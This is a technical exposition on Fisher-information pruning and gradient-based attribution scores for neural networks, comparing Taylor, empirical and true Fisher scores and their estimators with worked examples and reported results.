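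The squared gradient on the right is what they keep. The other term averages to zero, as in the derivation of the Fisher matrix, if each label occurs in the data as often as the network predicts. A trained network meets this condition only roughly, so the average squared gradient is an approximation to $H_{kk}$. With $g_{nk}$ for the gradient on example $n$ out of $N$, the Fisher pruning score is

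$$\Delta_k=\frac{w_k^2}{2N}\sum_{n=1}^N g_{nk}^2.$$

Since the gradients come from the labels in the data, the average is strictly an empirical Fisher value.

Moving the weight inside the sum shows the link to the Taylor score:

$$\Delta_k=\frac1{2N}\sum_{n=1}^N (g_{nk}w_k)^2.$$

The score is half the average of $(g_{nk}w_k)^2$, the square of gradient times weight. Theis and colleagues dropped the first-order term, which is the average of $g_{nk}w_k$.

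### Masks on feature maps

To score a whole feature map, Theis and colleagues multiply it by a mask that is 1 if the network keeps the map and 0 if it does not. This is the gate that Mozer and Smolensky put on each unit. On image $n$, the slope of the loss with respect to the mask is

$$s_n=\sum_{j=1}^{M}z_j\,\frac{\partial L_n}{\partial z_j},$$

where $z_j$ is the map's activation at position $j$ and $M$ is the number of positions. The mask equals 1 before pruning, so its squared value drops out of the formula and the score is $\frac1{2N}\sum_n s_n^2$.

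As in the Taylor score, contributions from different positions in a map can cancel because they are summed before squaring. *Group Fisher Pruning for Practical Network Compression* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) applies the same rule to maps in different layers. A skip connection adds one layer's output to another's, so removing a map often requires removing its counterparts in other layers. Liu and colleagues give each such group one shared mask. By the chain rule, its slope is the sum of the separate slopes, and they square that sum.

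Theis and colleagues also derive the score without using the loss. They measure the effect of pruning as the KL divergence between the original network's predictions and the masked network's, averaged over images. The KL divergence has no first-order term, whether or not training has converged, so its second-order approximation is half the mask's Fisher value. On this reading, the score measures how far pruning would move the predictions, even if they were wrong before pruning.

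This derivation needs the predictions to be close to the data, although Theis and colleagues present it as not needing this. The Fisher value itself doesn't depend on that assumption, because it averages over the network's own predictions. The assumption enters in the last step, where they use the labels in the data instead.

### Absolute values and squares

In the same notation, the 2017 Taylor score (before normalisation) and the Fisher pruning score of a feature map are

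$$\text{Taylor}=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^N\frac{|s_n|}{M},\qquad\text{Fisher}=\frac1{2N}\sum_{n=1}^N s_n^2.$$

The factor of one half doesn't affect the ranking. Dividing by $M$ matters only for comparisons between layers. In VGG-16 with its usual input of 224 by 224 pixels, a map in the first layer has 50,176 positions and a map in the last convolutional layer has 196. Taking the mean instead of the sum shrinks the scores in the first layer 256 times more than those in the last. Normalising by layer cancels $M$.

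Squaring the slopes gives more weight to maps that matter a lot on a few images. Suppose one map has a slope of size 1 on every image, and another has a slope of size 4 on one image in ten and zero on the rest. The average absolute slopes are 1 and 0.4, so the first map has the higher Taylor score. The average squared slopes are 1 and 1.6, so the second has the higher Fisher score. A map that responds only to a rare kind of object is like the second one.

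If the slopes of each map are normally distributed, as Molchanov and colleagues assumed in 2017, and have mean zero, then a map's Taylor score is proportional to the standard deviation of its slopes and its Fisher score is proportional to their variance. Both scores therefore rank the maps within a layer identically.

The agreement depends on every map's slopes having the same shape of distribution, which is doubtful in ReLU networks. A map's slope is exactly zero on any image where the map is inactive. Suppose two maps have equal Fisher values, but one is active on every image and the other on only 1% of images. If the slopes of both are normally distributed when the maps are active, the rarely active map has a Taylor score ten times lower.

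In practice, the difference may matter little for pruning. Theis and colleagues compared the methods on FastGaze, a gaze-prediction network with 2,803 feature maps. They removed ten maps at a time, re-estimated the scores after each round and kept the remaining parameters fixed. Without a penalty on computation, Fisher pruning and the 2017 method performed equally well, whether or not the Taylor scores were normalised. On the bird images, normalisation had greatly improved the Taylor score's agreement with the oracle. However, the gaze experiment measured performance after pruning. Two rankings can do equally well on that measure if they agree on which maps are nearly useless, so the result is weaker evidence that they would agree on which maps matter most.

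### Squaring before or after averaging

In 2019, Molchanov and colleagues at NVIDIA also used squares. They defined a component's importance as the squared change in loss when it is removed, and estimated it to first order as $(g_kw_k)^2$. For a filter, they can either sum the products $g_kw_k$ over its weights and square the total, or square each product and then sum. A gate placed after the filter gives the square of the total, because multiplying the filter's output by 1.01 has the same effect as multiplying all its weights and its bias by 1.01. The slope of the loss at the gate is therefore the sum of gradient times weight over the filter's parameters.

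Once training has brought the average slope to zero, the average squared slope equals the slope's variance across examples. If the loss is also the negative log-probability, this variance is the gate's diagonal entry in the Fisher information matrix.

This identity requires squaring the slope on each example and then averaging, but their pruning procedure averages the gradient over a minibatch first. If slopes have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and a minibatch holds $B$ independently drawn examples, the expected score is

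$$\mu^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{B}.$$

If $\mu$ is zero for every filter, this is the Fisher value divided by $B$, and the ranking is the same. Otherwise, averaging increases the mean's share of the score. With 256 images per batch, the size they used on ImageNet, a mean slope of $\sigma/16$ contributes half the score. The two-weight logistic regression also shows the effect of averaging. Gradient times weight is $1$ for one label and $-1$ for the other, so the average square is 1 for single examples, 0.5 for randomly drawn pairs and 0 for the whole dataset as one batch.

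Averaging first makes the score a worse estimate of Fisher information, but it may predict the oracle better, since the oracle also averages the loss over images before comparing. Molchanov and colleagues tested both versions on three ImageNet classifiers, using a few thousand images. The table gives Spearman correlations with the measured change in loss.

| Network | 2019 score, all layers together | 2019 score, average within layers | Squaring per example, all layers together | 2017 score, all layers together |
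|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 0.965 | 0.870 | 0.944 | 0.287 |
| VGG11-BN | 0.999 | 0.974 | 0.982 | 0.968 |
| DenseNet-201 | 0.932 | 0.849 | 0.944 | 0.472 |

The paper's main correlation, above 93%, comes from ranking the filters of all layers together, so part of it reflects differences between layers. The correlation within a layer averaged 0.85 to 0.97, which is more relevant to judging which filters in a given layer matter. Squaring each example's contribution separately did slightly worse on two of the networks and slightly better on the third. Molchanov and colleagues were surprised that it brought no improvement, and suggest this is because the contributions no longer combine before squaring.

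The position of the gate mattered more. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, moving the gate from after a batch-normalisation layer to before it cut the correlation for the first convolution in each block from 0.955 to 0.275. Batch normalisation rescales each feature map to a standard spread over the batch, so making the map 1% larger beforehand changes almost nothing. The slope for the batch is therefore close to zero, even though removing the map may do a lot of damage. The slopes on individual examples need not be zero, which probably explains why squaring per example still gave a correlation of 0.642 with the gate before the layer.

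In the same network, some diagonal entries of the exact Hessian were negative. Optimal Brain Damage therefore gave the corresponding filters negative scores and removed them first, which lowered accuracy. A Fisher score cannot be negative, so it avoids this problem.

### Four scores under rescaling

We now have four scores for a single weight: gradient size, $|g_k|$; diagonal Fisher, $F_{kk}$; gradient times weight, $|g_kw_k|$; and the Fisher pruning score, $\tfrac12w_k^2F_{kk}$. Papers often call any of them "importance" or "sensitivity".

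A network with one ReLU unit shows the difference. The input is 1, the unit's incoming and outgoing weights are both 1, and the output bias is $-1$, so the logit is $1\cdot1-1=0$ and both classes have probability 0.5. The correct label is 0, so the loss rises by 0.5 per unit of logit. Multiplying the incoming weight by 10 and dividing the outgoing weight by 10 leaves the logit at $0.1\cdot10-1=0$.

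| Score | Incoming weight, before | Incoming weight, after | Outgoing weight, before | Outgoing weight, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient size | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Diagonal Fisher | 0.25 | 0.0025 | 0.25 | 25 |
| Gradient times weight | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Fisher pruning score | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 |

After the rescaling, the outgoing weight has 100 times the gradient of the incoming one and 10,000 times its Fisher value. Neither weight has become more or less necessary, since setting either to zero still makes the logit $-1$. Both scores that include the weight are unchanged. Theis and colleagues use this rescaling to explain why simpler rankings of filters, by the size of their weights or activations, did badly in their gaze experiment.

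Gradient size and diagonal Fisher are still useful to someone who plans to adjust the weights, because they describe how the network responds to small changes from the weights' current values. But they do not show how much the network relies on a weight.

The two-weight logistic regression leads to the same conclusion without any rescaling. Its weights are 2 and $-1$, its input is $(1,2)$, and the two labels are equally common.

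| | First weight | Second weight |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient size, for either label | 0.5 | 1 |
| Diagonal Fisher | 0.25 | 1 |
| Gradient times weight, for either label | 1 | 1 |
| Fisher pruning score | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Measured rise in average loss on removal | 0.434 | 0.434 |

By diagonal Fisher, the second weight is four times as important as the first, because its input is twice as large. But the second weight is half as large in magnitude, so one weight adds 2 to the logit and the other subtracts 2. Removing either moves the logit by 2, and the average loss rises by the same amount whichever is removed. The Fisher pruning score is correctly equal for the two weights, but it overestimates the rise in loss by about 15% because it treats the curvature as constant, when it falls from 0.25 at a logit of 0 to 0.105 at a logit of 2 or $-2$.

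### Pruning by Fisher value alone

Researchers had tried ranking weights by Fisher information before Theis and colleagues. In *Ranking the parameters of deep neural networks using the fisher information*, Tu, Berisha and colleagues (2016) used diagonal Fisher values to shrink an autoencoder (a network that compresses its input) for data on the gait of people with Parkinson's disease. In a follow-up on handwritten digits, *Reducing the Model Order of Deep Neural Networks Using Information Theory* (2016), they found that pruning by diagonal Fisher alone quickly ruined accuracy. They therefore made 95% of the removals by weight size and the last 5% by Fisher value. For a loss of about one point of accuracy, this removed 94.72% of the 591,242 parameters in the fully connected layers, compared with 92.18% for weight size alone.

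Tu and colleagues blame the failure on the difficulty of estimating small Fisher values. The missing factor of $w_k^2$ could also cause it, since the diagonal Fisher does not account for how far a weight has to move to reach zero.

A much later experiment by Berman, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Pruning for Neural Architectures using Fisher Information Distances*, supports this second explanation. They treat removing a weight as a path from the trained network to the network without that weight, and measure its length with Fisher information. If the Fisher value stays constant along the path, the length is $\sqrt{F_{kk}}\,|w_k|$. The Fisher pruning score is half the square of this length, so both rank the weights identically. Berman and colleagues describe the diagonal Fisher alone as the usual form of Fisher pruning, but Theis and colleagues had included the weight in the score from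 the start.

They trained a small fully connected network and a small vision transformer on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10, then removed a growing share of the weights without retraining. The table shows the fraction of the original accuracy that remained, averaged over all pruning levels from no weights removed to all of them removed.

| Network and data | Weight size | Diagonal Fisher | Weight times root Fisher, computed once | Weight times root Fisher, recomputed at each step |
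|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 0.907 | 0.743 | 0.891 | 0.924 |
| Fully connected, CIFAR-10 | 0.633 | 0.634 | 0.890 | 0.893 |
| Transformer, MNIST | 0.764 | 0.565 | 0.783 | 0.865 |
| Transformer, CIFAR-10 | 0.678 | 0.484 | 0.751 | 0.791 |

Diagonal Fisher was worse than weight size in three of the four tests and level with it in the fourth. The product beat diagonal Fisher in all four, and it also beat weight size in all four when recomputed at each step. Results hardly improved when the Fisher value could vary along each weight's path, which should correct the kind of overestimate seen in the two-weight example. On the transformer trained on CIFAR-10, the varying version took 4.6 days instead of 37 seconds and got the same score, 0.791.

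Tu and colleagues saved time by taking their Fisher values from Adam, a training algorithm that keeps a running average of squared minibatch gradients. *Fishers for Free?* (2025) tests the same kind of shortcut in the Fisher pruning score, on the image classifier VGG-13. Pruning with the shortcut worked slightly worse than pruning with properly computed Fisher values and much better than random pruning.

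### Keeping both terms

For a single example, the first-order term that Theis and colleagues dropped is often larger than the second-order term they kept. In the ReLU network above, when the label is 0, the estimated change in loss from removing a weight is $-0.5+0.125=-0.375$, and the actual change is $-0.380$. When the label is 1, the estimate is $0.5+0.125=0.625$, and the actual change is $0.620$. Averaged over both labels, the first-order terms cancel, leaving $0.125$, close to the actual average of $0.120$. The Fisher pruning score therefore suits averages over data that a trained network fits well, but explaining one prediction or scoring a network that is still in training requires both terms.

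Bi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *FedFit*, keep both for the second reason. They prune during federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model without pooling their data, so the average gradient is far from zero. They remove the weights with the lowest values of

$$-g_kw_k+\tfrac12w_k^2F_{kk},$$

which include any whose removal should lower the loss. On SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, their ResNet-18 was about 7% more accurate than the best competing method. But FedFit also changes how removed weights grow back, so the gain can't be credited to the first-order term alone.

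*Fishing For Cheap And Efficient Pruners At Initialization*, by Gollini Navarrete, Cuadrado and colleagues (2025), compares all four scores. They pruned a ResNet-18 before training, trained the remaining weights on CIFAR-10 and measured test accuracy. With 99% of the weights removed, pruning by gradient size gave 83.5% accuracy and pruning by diagonal Fisher gave 82.1%. The versions that include the weight did better, at 84.5% for gradient times weight and 83.7% for the Fisher pruning score. With 90% removed, the accuracies for all four scores were within half a percentage point of each other. Because the network was trained after pruning, these figures measure how well the remaining weights can learn, not how much a trained network depends on the removed ones.

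Gollini Navarrete and colleagues also propose a combined score, which reached 84.9%, but its first-order term has the wrong sign:

$$\Big|g_kw_k+\tfrac12w_k^2F_{kk}\Big|.$$

This formula estimates the effect of doubling a weight, since doubling changes the weight by $+w_k$ and removing it changes it by $-w_k$. For the ReLU network with label 0, the formula gives 0.625. Doubling the outgoing weight raises the loss by 0.620, but removing it lowers the loss by 0.380. The error matters most when the two terms are of similar size.

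Orabi, Zagitov and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Aware Hybrid QUBO Optimization for Structured Neural Network Pruning*, add a Taylor score and a Fisher score together as separate penalties. Their method searches for the best set of filters to remove, so it can also account for pairs of filters. They removed 858 of the 2,368 filters in a network that cleans up noisy photographs, and measured image quality in decibels, where higher is better. The unpruned network scored 37.26. With the Taylor penalty alone, the pruned network scored 34.79, about the same as ordinary Taylor pruning at 34.81. Adding the Fisher penalty raised the score to 35.07. They chose the strength of each penalty by trial on validation images, so some of the improvement may come from having one more number to tune.

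## Which version of the Fisher matrix is being computed, and does it matter?

A "Fisher" score for a weight can come from any of five calculations, which differ in where the labels come from and in whether they square the gradients before or after averaging. For a given weight, let $g_n(y)$ be the derivative of $\log p(y\mid x_n,\theta)$ with respect to that weight. The label in the data is $y_n$, and $\hat y_n$ is a label sampled from the network's predictions. There are $N$ inputs and $C$ classes, and a minibatch holds $B$ examples.

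| Version | Formula for one weight | Backward passes | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact sum over labels | $\frac1N\sum_n\sum_y p(y\mid x_n)\,g_n(y)^2$ | $NC$ | The true Fisher value, with no error |
| Sampled labels | $\frac1N\sum_n g_n(\hat y_n)^2$ | $N$ | The true Fisher value, with random error |
| Data labels (empirical Fisher) | $\frac1N\sum_n g_n(y_n)^2$ | $N$ | The average squared loss gradient |
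| Squared minibatch gradient | $\big(\frac1B\sum_n g_n(y_n)\big)^2$ | 1 per batch | The squared mean gradient, plus $1/B$ of the variance |
| Adam's running average | $v_t=\beta v_{t-1}+(1-\beta)\big(\frac1B\sum_n g_n(y_n)\big)^2$ | None after training | The squared minibatch gradient, averaged over recent training steps |

The name a paper uses is not a reliable guide to which version it computes. As Kunstner and colleagues note, statisticians often say "empirical Fisher" when the inputs come from a dataset but the labels come from the model, a version that machine-learning papers simply call the Fisher. Some machine-learning papers also say just "Fisher" when the labels come from the dataset.

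The exact sum is rarely practical to compute. Sun (2026), in *Deterministic Bounds and Random Estimates of Metric Tensors on Neuromanifolds*, computed it for 8,192 inputs, which took 8,192 backward passes per class, or 819,200 for a dataset with 100 classes. In a language model, every position in a text has tens of thousands of classes or more, one for each possible token. Kalle, Ouerfelli and colleagues (2026), in *Complete-SVD*, estimated that computing a closely related matrix directly for Llama 2-7B would take 66 million backward passes per sequence of 2,048 tokens.

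Sampling labels takes no more computation than using the data's labels, since only the source of the label changes. Some programs use the most likely label instead of a random one, which removes the randomness but biases the result. In squared-error regression, for example, the most likely output is the prediction itself, so the gradient is always zero.

Squaring the gradient of a whole batch adds a product $2g_ng_m$ for every pair of examples. If the labels are sampled from the network, these products average to zero because the gradient for each input has mean zero. The squared minibatch gradient, multiplied by the batch size $B$, is therefore an unbiased estimate of the true Fisher value. Kalle and colleagues use the same cancellation across the positions of a text to estimate the Fisher matrix with a few dozen backward passes per sequence. The products need not cancel if the labels come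 from the data.

Adam's average also includes gradients from earlier versions of the network. With the usual setting of $\beta=0.999$, a gradient from 1,000 steps ago still counts 37% as much as the current one.

### A prediction of 0.9

Suppose a two-class logistic regression gives the correct class a probability of 0.9. For a weight attached to an input feature $x$, the gradient of the log-probability is $(1-0.9)x=0.1x$ if the label is the correct class and $(0-0.9)x=-0.9x$ if it is the other class. The empirical Fisher squares the gradient for the label in the data, which gives $0.01x^2$. If the data contain the other label instead, it gives $0.81x^2$. The true Fisher averages over both labels at the network's own rates:

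$$0.9\times0.01\,x^2+0.1\times0.81\,x^2=0.09\,x^2.$$

For this one input, switching versions multiplies every weight's score by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same. The choice matters when we average over inputs. Suppose the network predicts each of 1,000 inputs with 90% confidence and is wrong on 10 of them. In the empirical Fisher, the factors for the 990 correct predictions add up to 9.9, and those for the 10 errors add up to 8.1. The errors therefore supply 45% of the total, compared with 1% in the true Fisher.

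The two versions suit different explanations. A high empirical Fisher value may mark a weight that affects a few confident mistakes, which is useful to someone studying errors, but a mislabelled picture can raise the value in the same way as a real mistake. The true Fisher measures how sensitive the predictions are to each weight, whether or not those predictions are correct.

In general, if the network gives class 1 a probability of $p$ and a fraction $q$ of such inputs really belong to class 1, the factors differ by

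$$\text{empirical}-\text{true}=(q-p)(1-2p).$$

The difference is zero if the network is calibrated ($q=p$). If it is right 99% of the time when it is 90% confident, the empirical factor is 0.018, a fifth of the true one. The difference is also zero at $p=0.5$, whatever the labels. The two-weight logistic regression used earlier predicts 0.5, so both versions give the same matrix for it.

With three or more classes, a weight's Fisher value can be zero in one version and positive in another, even on a single input. Suppose a network gives "dog" 0.8, "cat" 0.1 and "fox" 0.1, and the picture shows a dog. Increasing a certain weight by a small amount raises the cat logit and lowers the fox logit by that same amount. To first order, the probability of "dog" doesn't change, so the weight's empirical Fisher value is zero. Its true Fisher value is $0.1+0.1=0.2$, because the weight moves probability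 between the two wrong answers. Someone who used the empirical Fisher to study why the network gives "cat" any probability would miss this weight.

### Does the empirical Fisher measure curvature?

Kunstner and colleagues argue that in general it does not, and they answer two common defences of it.

One defence of the empirical Fisher is that it is a kind of Gauss-Newton matrix, but unlike the usual one, it isn't guaranteed to approximate the Hessian well when the network fits the data well. The usual Gauss-Newton matrix leaves out the part of the Hessian that comes from the curvature of the logits, which disappears when the fit is perfect. The empirical Fisher instead leaves out the part that comes from the curvature of the correct label's probability $p$. That part is multiplied by $-1/p$, whose size is never below 1, so the factor doesn't shrink to zero as the fit improves.

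Fitting a line $y=\theta x$ by least squares shows how the empirical Fisher can differ from the curvature of the loss. For one data point, the curvature and the true Fisher are both $x^2$, but the empirical Fisher is $r^2x^2$, where $r$ is the error of the fit. With an error of 0.1 it is 100 times too small, and with an error of 3 it is 9 times too large. As the fit improves, the empirical Fisher shrinks to zero while the curvature stays the same.

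The other defence is that the two matrices agree near the minimum of the loss. Kunstner and colleagues show that this also requires a model that can represent the true label probabilities and enough data, relative to the model's capacity, to find them. They tested the first condition with logistic regression on 1,000 points from two clusters. When the clusters had the same spread, as logistic regression implicitly assumes, the matrices agreed well at the minimum. When the spreads differed, the matrices disagreed, even though the classifier had reached its lowest possible loss. High accuracy did not indicate agreement, since accuracy was at least 85% in the cases where the matrices disagreed and 73% in the case where they agreed.

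Large networks tend to fail the second condition because they can fit their training examples almost perfectly. For a classifier, both matrices then shrink, but the empirical Fisher shrinks much faster. When the correct class has a probability of 0.999, the factor in the two-class example is 0.000001 for the empirical Fisher and 0.000999 for the true Fisher, which is about a thousand times larger. Computing the score on held-out data avoids much of this problem, but the network may still be overconfident on that data.

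Kunstner and colleagues suggest that the empirical Fisher still helps in training because it measures gradient noise, which an optimiser can use to take smaller steps where examples disagree. They are more worried about researchers who use it as a stand-in for the Hessian when studying a network's properties, since an error there leads to false conclusions rather than just slow training. That concern applies directly to using it for explanation.

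### Results in practice

*Fishers for Free?* tests whether Adam's running average can replace the empirical Fisher, in six settings that cover five applications. Each setting also has a baseline that uses neither.

| Setting | Measure | Empirical Fisher | Adam's average | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging eight fine-tuned language models | Accuracy | 53.6 | 58.0 | 48.5 |
| Merging text classifiers by a second method | Accuracy | 93.99 | 94.00 | 93.88 |
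| Pruning 75% of an image classifier | Accuracy | 64.8 | 63.9 | 58.8 |
| Choosing which fine-tuned weights to keep | Average benchmark score | 82.4 | 82.3 | 73.2 |
| Predicting which task is best to train on first | Mean reciprocal rank | 0.421 | 0.468 | 0.136 |
| Learning ten image tasks in turn | Accuracy | 76.0 | 75.3 | 61.8 |

The gap between the two scores is largest in the first merging experiment, but it depends on when training stops. Using each model's best checkpoint instead of its last reverses the order, with the empirical Fisher at 59.0 and Adam's average at 55.1.

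The pruning experiment applied the Fisher pruning score to VGG-13 trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. With 25% of the parameters removed, accuracy was 67.0% for the empirical Fisher, 66.7% for Adam's average and 65.9% for random pruning. With 50% removed, the figures were 66.9%, 65.9% and 64.0%, in the same order. With 75% removed, both scores were further ahead of random pruning. The empirical Fisher did better after 15 epochs of training, but Adam's average was slightly ahead after 10, at 64.3% against 64.0%, with standard deviations of 0.6 and 0.7. Using Adam's average saved little time here, because computing the empirical Fisher took only 2.5 seconds, but it saved over 14 hours when predicting which tasks help one another.

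Scale matters when the score does more than rank weights. In the experiment with ten image tasks, the score sets how strongly the training method resists changes to each weight. Adam's average is on a different scale from the empirical Fisher, and without an adjustment for this difference, accuracy fell to 61.5%, no better than with no protection.

These results make Adam's average a reasonable substitute for the empirical Fisher in such applications. They don't answer Kunstner and colleagues' criticism, because both scores use data labels and the experiments never compute the true Fisher. The experiments also measure performance, so they don't show whether the two scores pick out the same weights, which is what matters for explanation.

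Kalle and colleagues come closer to directly testing the true Fisher against the empirical one. They compress language models by replacing each weight matrix with the product of two smaller ones, and use a Fisher matrix to decide which errors matter least. They approximate the Fisher matrix with K-FAC, which keeps some of the interactions between weights. The table shows results for keeping 70% of the parameters in the compressed layers. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better. Accuracy is the average over six question-answering and reasoning tests.

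| Model | Wikipedia perplexity, empirical / true | Penn Treebank perplexity, empirical / true | Accuracy, empirical / true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3-8B | 19.4 / 16.0 | 253.5 / 172.7 | 40.7 / 45.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 9.3 / 10.3 | 110.7 / 98.8 | 45.8 / 46.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.7 / 14.2 | 94.0 / 82.8 | 46.8 / 48.6 |

Kalle and colleagues also tested a milder compression that kept 90%, and measured perplexity on a third collection of text. Across both compression levels, the true Fisher gave higher accuracy for every model and lower perplexity in 14 of 18 comparisons. Some of this advantage may have other causes, because they took the empirical Fisher results from another group's paper, and their own method averages over more gradients per sequence, which makes its estimates less noisy.

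The true Fisher wasn't the best choice for every purpose either. Kalle and colleagues' main method gives all changes in the logits equal weight, whatever the predicted probabilities, so it doesn't use a Fisher matrix. It had the lowest perplexity of all the methods on both text collections that were not used in the compression.

### How noisy are the estimates?

Sampled labels give the right answer on average, but a single draw can be far off. In the 0.9 example, one sampled label gives a factor of 0.01 nine times out of ten and 0.81 otherwise. The standard deviation is 0.24, or 2.7 times the true value of 0.09. At a probability of 0.99, it is 9.8 times the true value, so a confident network needs more draws. Soen and Sun show that the variance is inversely proportional to the number of draws, so 100 draws reduce the standard deviation in the 0.9 example from 2.7 to 0.27 times the true value.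 The draws can come from different inputs, and one label for each of 10,000 similar inputs would reduce it to about 3% of the true value.

Drawing the inputs at random adds another source of error. Sun gives the example of a model with one weight close to zero, whose Fisher value is a quarter of the average squared input. The variance of the estimate depends on the fourth power of the input. If very large inputs occasionally occur, the estimate's standard deviation can be any multiple of the true value, so no fixed sample size is large enough for every dataset.

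Sun also proposes an estimator that needs only one backward pass per batch. For every input and every label, it multiplies the log-probability by the square root of the probability and by a random sign $\xi_{ny}$, which is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal chance:

$$h=\sum_n\sum_y \xi_{ny}\sqrt{p(y\mid x_n)}\;\log p(y\mid x_n).$$

Differentiating $h$ with the square roots held fixed and squaring the result gives an unbiased estimate of the Fisher value summed over the batch. The random signs make the unwanted products cancel on average. In the 0.9 example, the estimate is either 0.036 or 0.144, which average to 0.09. Its standard deviation is 0.6 times the true value, compared with 2.7 for one sampled label.

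For any classifier and any fixed batch, the standard deviation of this estimator is at most $\sqrt2$ times the true value. This bound is large for a single batch, but it falls to about 12% of the true value over 128 batches that contribute equally. It applies only to the inputs in those batches and doesn't measure how well they represent other data.

Sun checked the estimator against exact diagonal values for six combinations of model and task, and its average relative error per parameter was between 0.11 and 0.22. For the empirical Fisher, the error was 0.17 on two image classifiers, but 53.9 on a language model fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and 56.8 on a speech model. Parameters with tiny true values can dominate these averages. Sun also reports using one backward pass per batch for the empirical Fisher. An ordinary pass gives only the batch's summed gradient,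 so Sun probably squared the minibatch gradient, in which case some of the error would come from squaring after summing.

Sun's theoretical bounds concern the labels alone. For any prediction, there is some label for which the empirical Fisher of the logits differs from the true one by at least

$$2\lVert p\rVert^2-2p_{\min},$$

where $\lVert p\rVert^2$ is the sum of the squared probabilities, $p_{\min}$ is the smallest probability, and the difference is the root of the summed squared errors in all entries. For probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 the bound is 1.44. This is exactly the error when the data contain the less likely label, since each of the four entries is then off by 0.72. As confidence approaches 1, the bound approaches 2 while the true Fisher approaches zero. The empirical Fisher is therefore furthest from the true one on confident mistakes.

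Sun also gives an approximation for confident networks that needs less computation. It keeps only the largest eigenvector of the matrix $\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^\top$. The approximation never overstates a diagonal Fisher value and is exact for two classes. On the two fine-tuned language classifiers, an estimate based on it had errors of 0.05 and 0.11, the lowest or close to the lowest of the methods tested. On image classifiers with 100 classes and an untrained last layer, the errors were 0.97 and 0.98, because the predictions were spread over many classes and one eigenvector captured little of the matrix.

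### What a paper needs to report

To interpret a Fisher score, a reader needs to know where the labels came from. If they came from the data, the score mixes sensitivity with error, and the paper should report the network's accuracy and calibration on those inputs. If they came from the network, the paper should state whether the calculation summed over all labels, sampled them or used the most likely one. If it sampled them, the paper should also report the number of draws and how much the ranking changes when the sampling is repeated.

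The order of squaring and averaging matters just as much, and so does the batch size if the averaging came first. The paper should also identify the checkpoint and the inputs, and say whether the network was trained on those inputs. If the score comes from Adam, the paper should give $\beta$ and the length of training. It should also say whether the score is a sum or a mean over inputs, and whether it includes the squared weight, as the Fisher pruning score does.

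A paper can report all of this in one sentence, such as "We computed diagonal Fisher values at the final checkpoint by sampling one label for each of 10,000 held-out images, squaring each gradient separately, and averaging the squares."

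## Can parameter gradients explain a single wrong prediction?

A Fisher score averaged over a dataset can't explain why a network got one image wrong. In *Where do Models go Wrong?*, Levin, Shu and colleagues (2022) instead take the loss gradient for a single misclassified image and look for the convolutional filters where it is unusually large. Their experiments show that these filters strongly influence the mistake. Showing that the filters are at fault is much harder, and several of the tests would probably have given the same results if they were not.

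### From a gradient to a ranking of filters

The method has three steps. The first is to differentiate the loss on an image $x$ with correct label $y$ with respect to every parameter, and drop the sign:

$$s_i=\left|\frac{\partial L(x,y)}{\partial\theta_i}\right|.$$

The image has to be one the network did not train on, because a network that has fitted its training images has gradients near zero on them. Since the loss is $-\log p(y\mid x,\theta)$, squaring $s_i$ gives the parameter's empirical Fisher value for a dataset of one example, so ranking the parameters by either score gives the same order.

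The second step averages $s_i$ over the $n_k$ weights in each filter $k$, giving $\bar s_k=\frac1{n_k}\sum_{i\in k}s_i$. ResNet-50, the main network in the study, has millions of weights but only about 25,000 filters. A single weight rarely has a describable role, whereas earlier research had found filters that respond to edges, textures or shapes. After averaging, the link to Fisher information is no longer exact. Two weights with gradients of 3 and 3 have the same average as two with gradients of 0 and 6, but the root mean square is 3 for the first pair and 4.2 for the second.

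The third step standardises the scores. Filters in ResNet-50's early layers have larger gradients than later ones on most images. Levin and colleagues suggest that this is because early filters detect simple features that occur everywhere, because early layers have fewer filters, and because the effects of early filters accumulate through the network. Ranking by $\bar s_k$ would therefore return many of the same early filters for every mistake. To find filters that are unusually sensitive on this image, they subtract each filter's mean over the ImageNet validation set and divide by its standard deviation:

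$$\hat s_k=\frac{\bar s_k-\mu_k}{\sigma_k}.$$

Suppose an early filter scores 0.35 on an image, with a mean of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.05, while a late filter scores 0.06, with a mean of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.01. The early filter has the larger gradient, but its standardised score is 1 and the late filter's is 4. An earlier version of the paper, by Levin, Borgnia and colleagues (2021) under the same title, used the absolute value of $\hat s_k$, so a filter with an unusually small gradient could also count as salient. The published version dropped the absolute value.

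Standardising also partly solves the problem that raw gradients depend on the scale of the weights. Rescaling a filter multiplies its gradients on every image by the same factor, and their mean and standard deviation by that factor too, so $\hat s_k$ stays the same. But in each filter of the next layer, only some of the weights change to compensate. This changes how much each weight's gradient contributes to that filter's average, which standardising can't undo.

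Kim (2026) proves in *Same Function, Different Gradients* that in networks with suitable pairs of weight matrices, rescaling can produce any ranking of the components by raw gradient size without changing any predictions. In 66 tests on text classifiers, typically only one of the top three attention heads stayed in the top three after rescaling.

### Why the correct label matters

The score can't be computed without the correct label, and the chain rule shows what the label does:

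$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial\theta_i}=\sum_c r_c\,\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial\theta_i}.$$

In the paper's main example, ResNet-50 gave a photograph of a great white shark a 78.36% probability of being a killer whale and a 4.07% probability of being a great white shark. The residuals (the predicted probability, minus 1 for the correct class) are $-0.96$ for the shark, $0.78$ for the killer whale and $0.18$ for the other 998 classes together. The gradient therefore mostly measures how strongly a parameter moves the killer-whale logit relative to the shark logit. That helps explain why the network preferred "killer whale" to "great white shark", but not why it chose a sea animal.

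Levin and colleagues also consider using the predicted label, which would let the method work on unlabeled images. In the shark example, the residual for "killer whale" would then be $-0.22$. At 99% confidence it would be $-0.01$, so the gradients would nearly vanish for the most confident decisions. Differentiating the logit, or the difference between two logits, would make more sense for explaining a decision rather than an error, because those gradients don't have to shrink as confidence grows.

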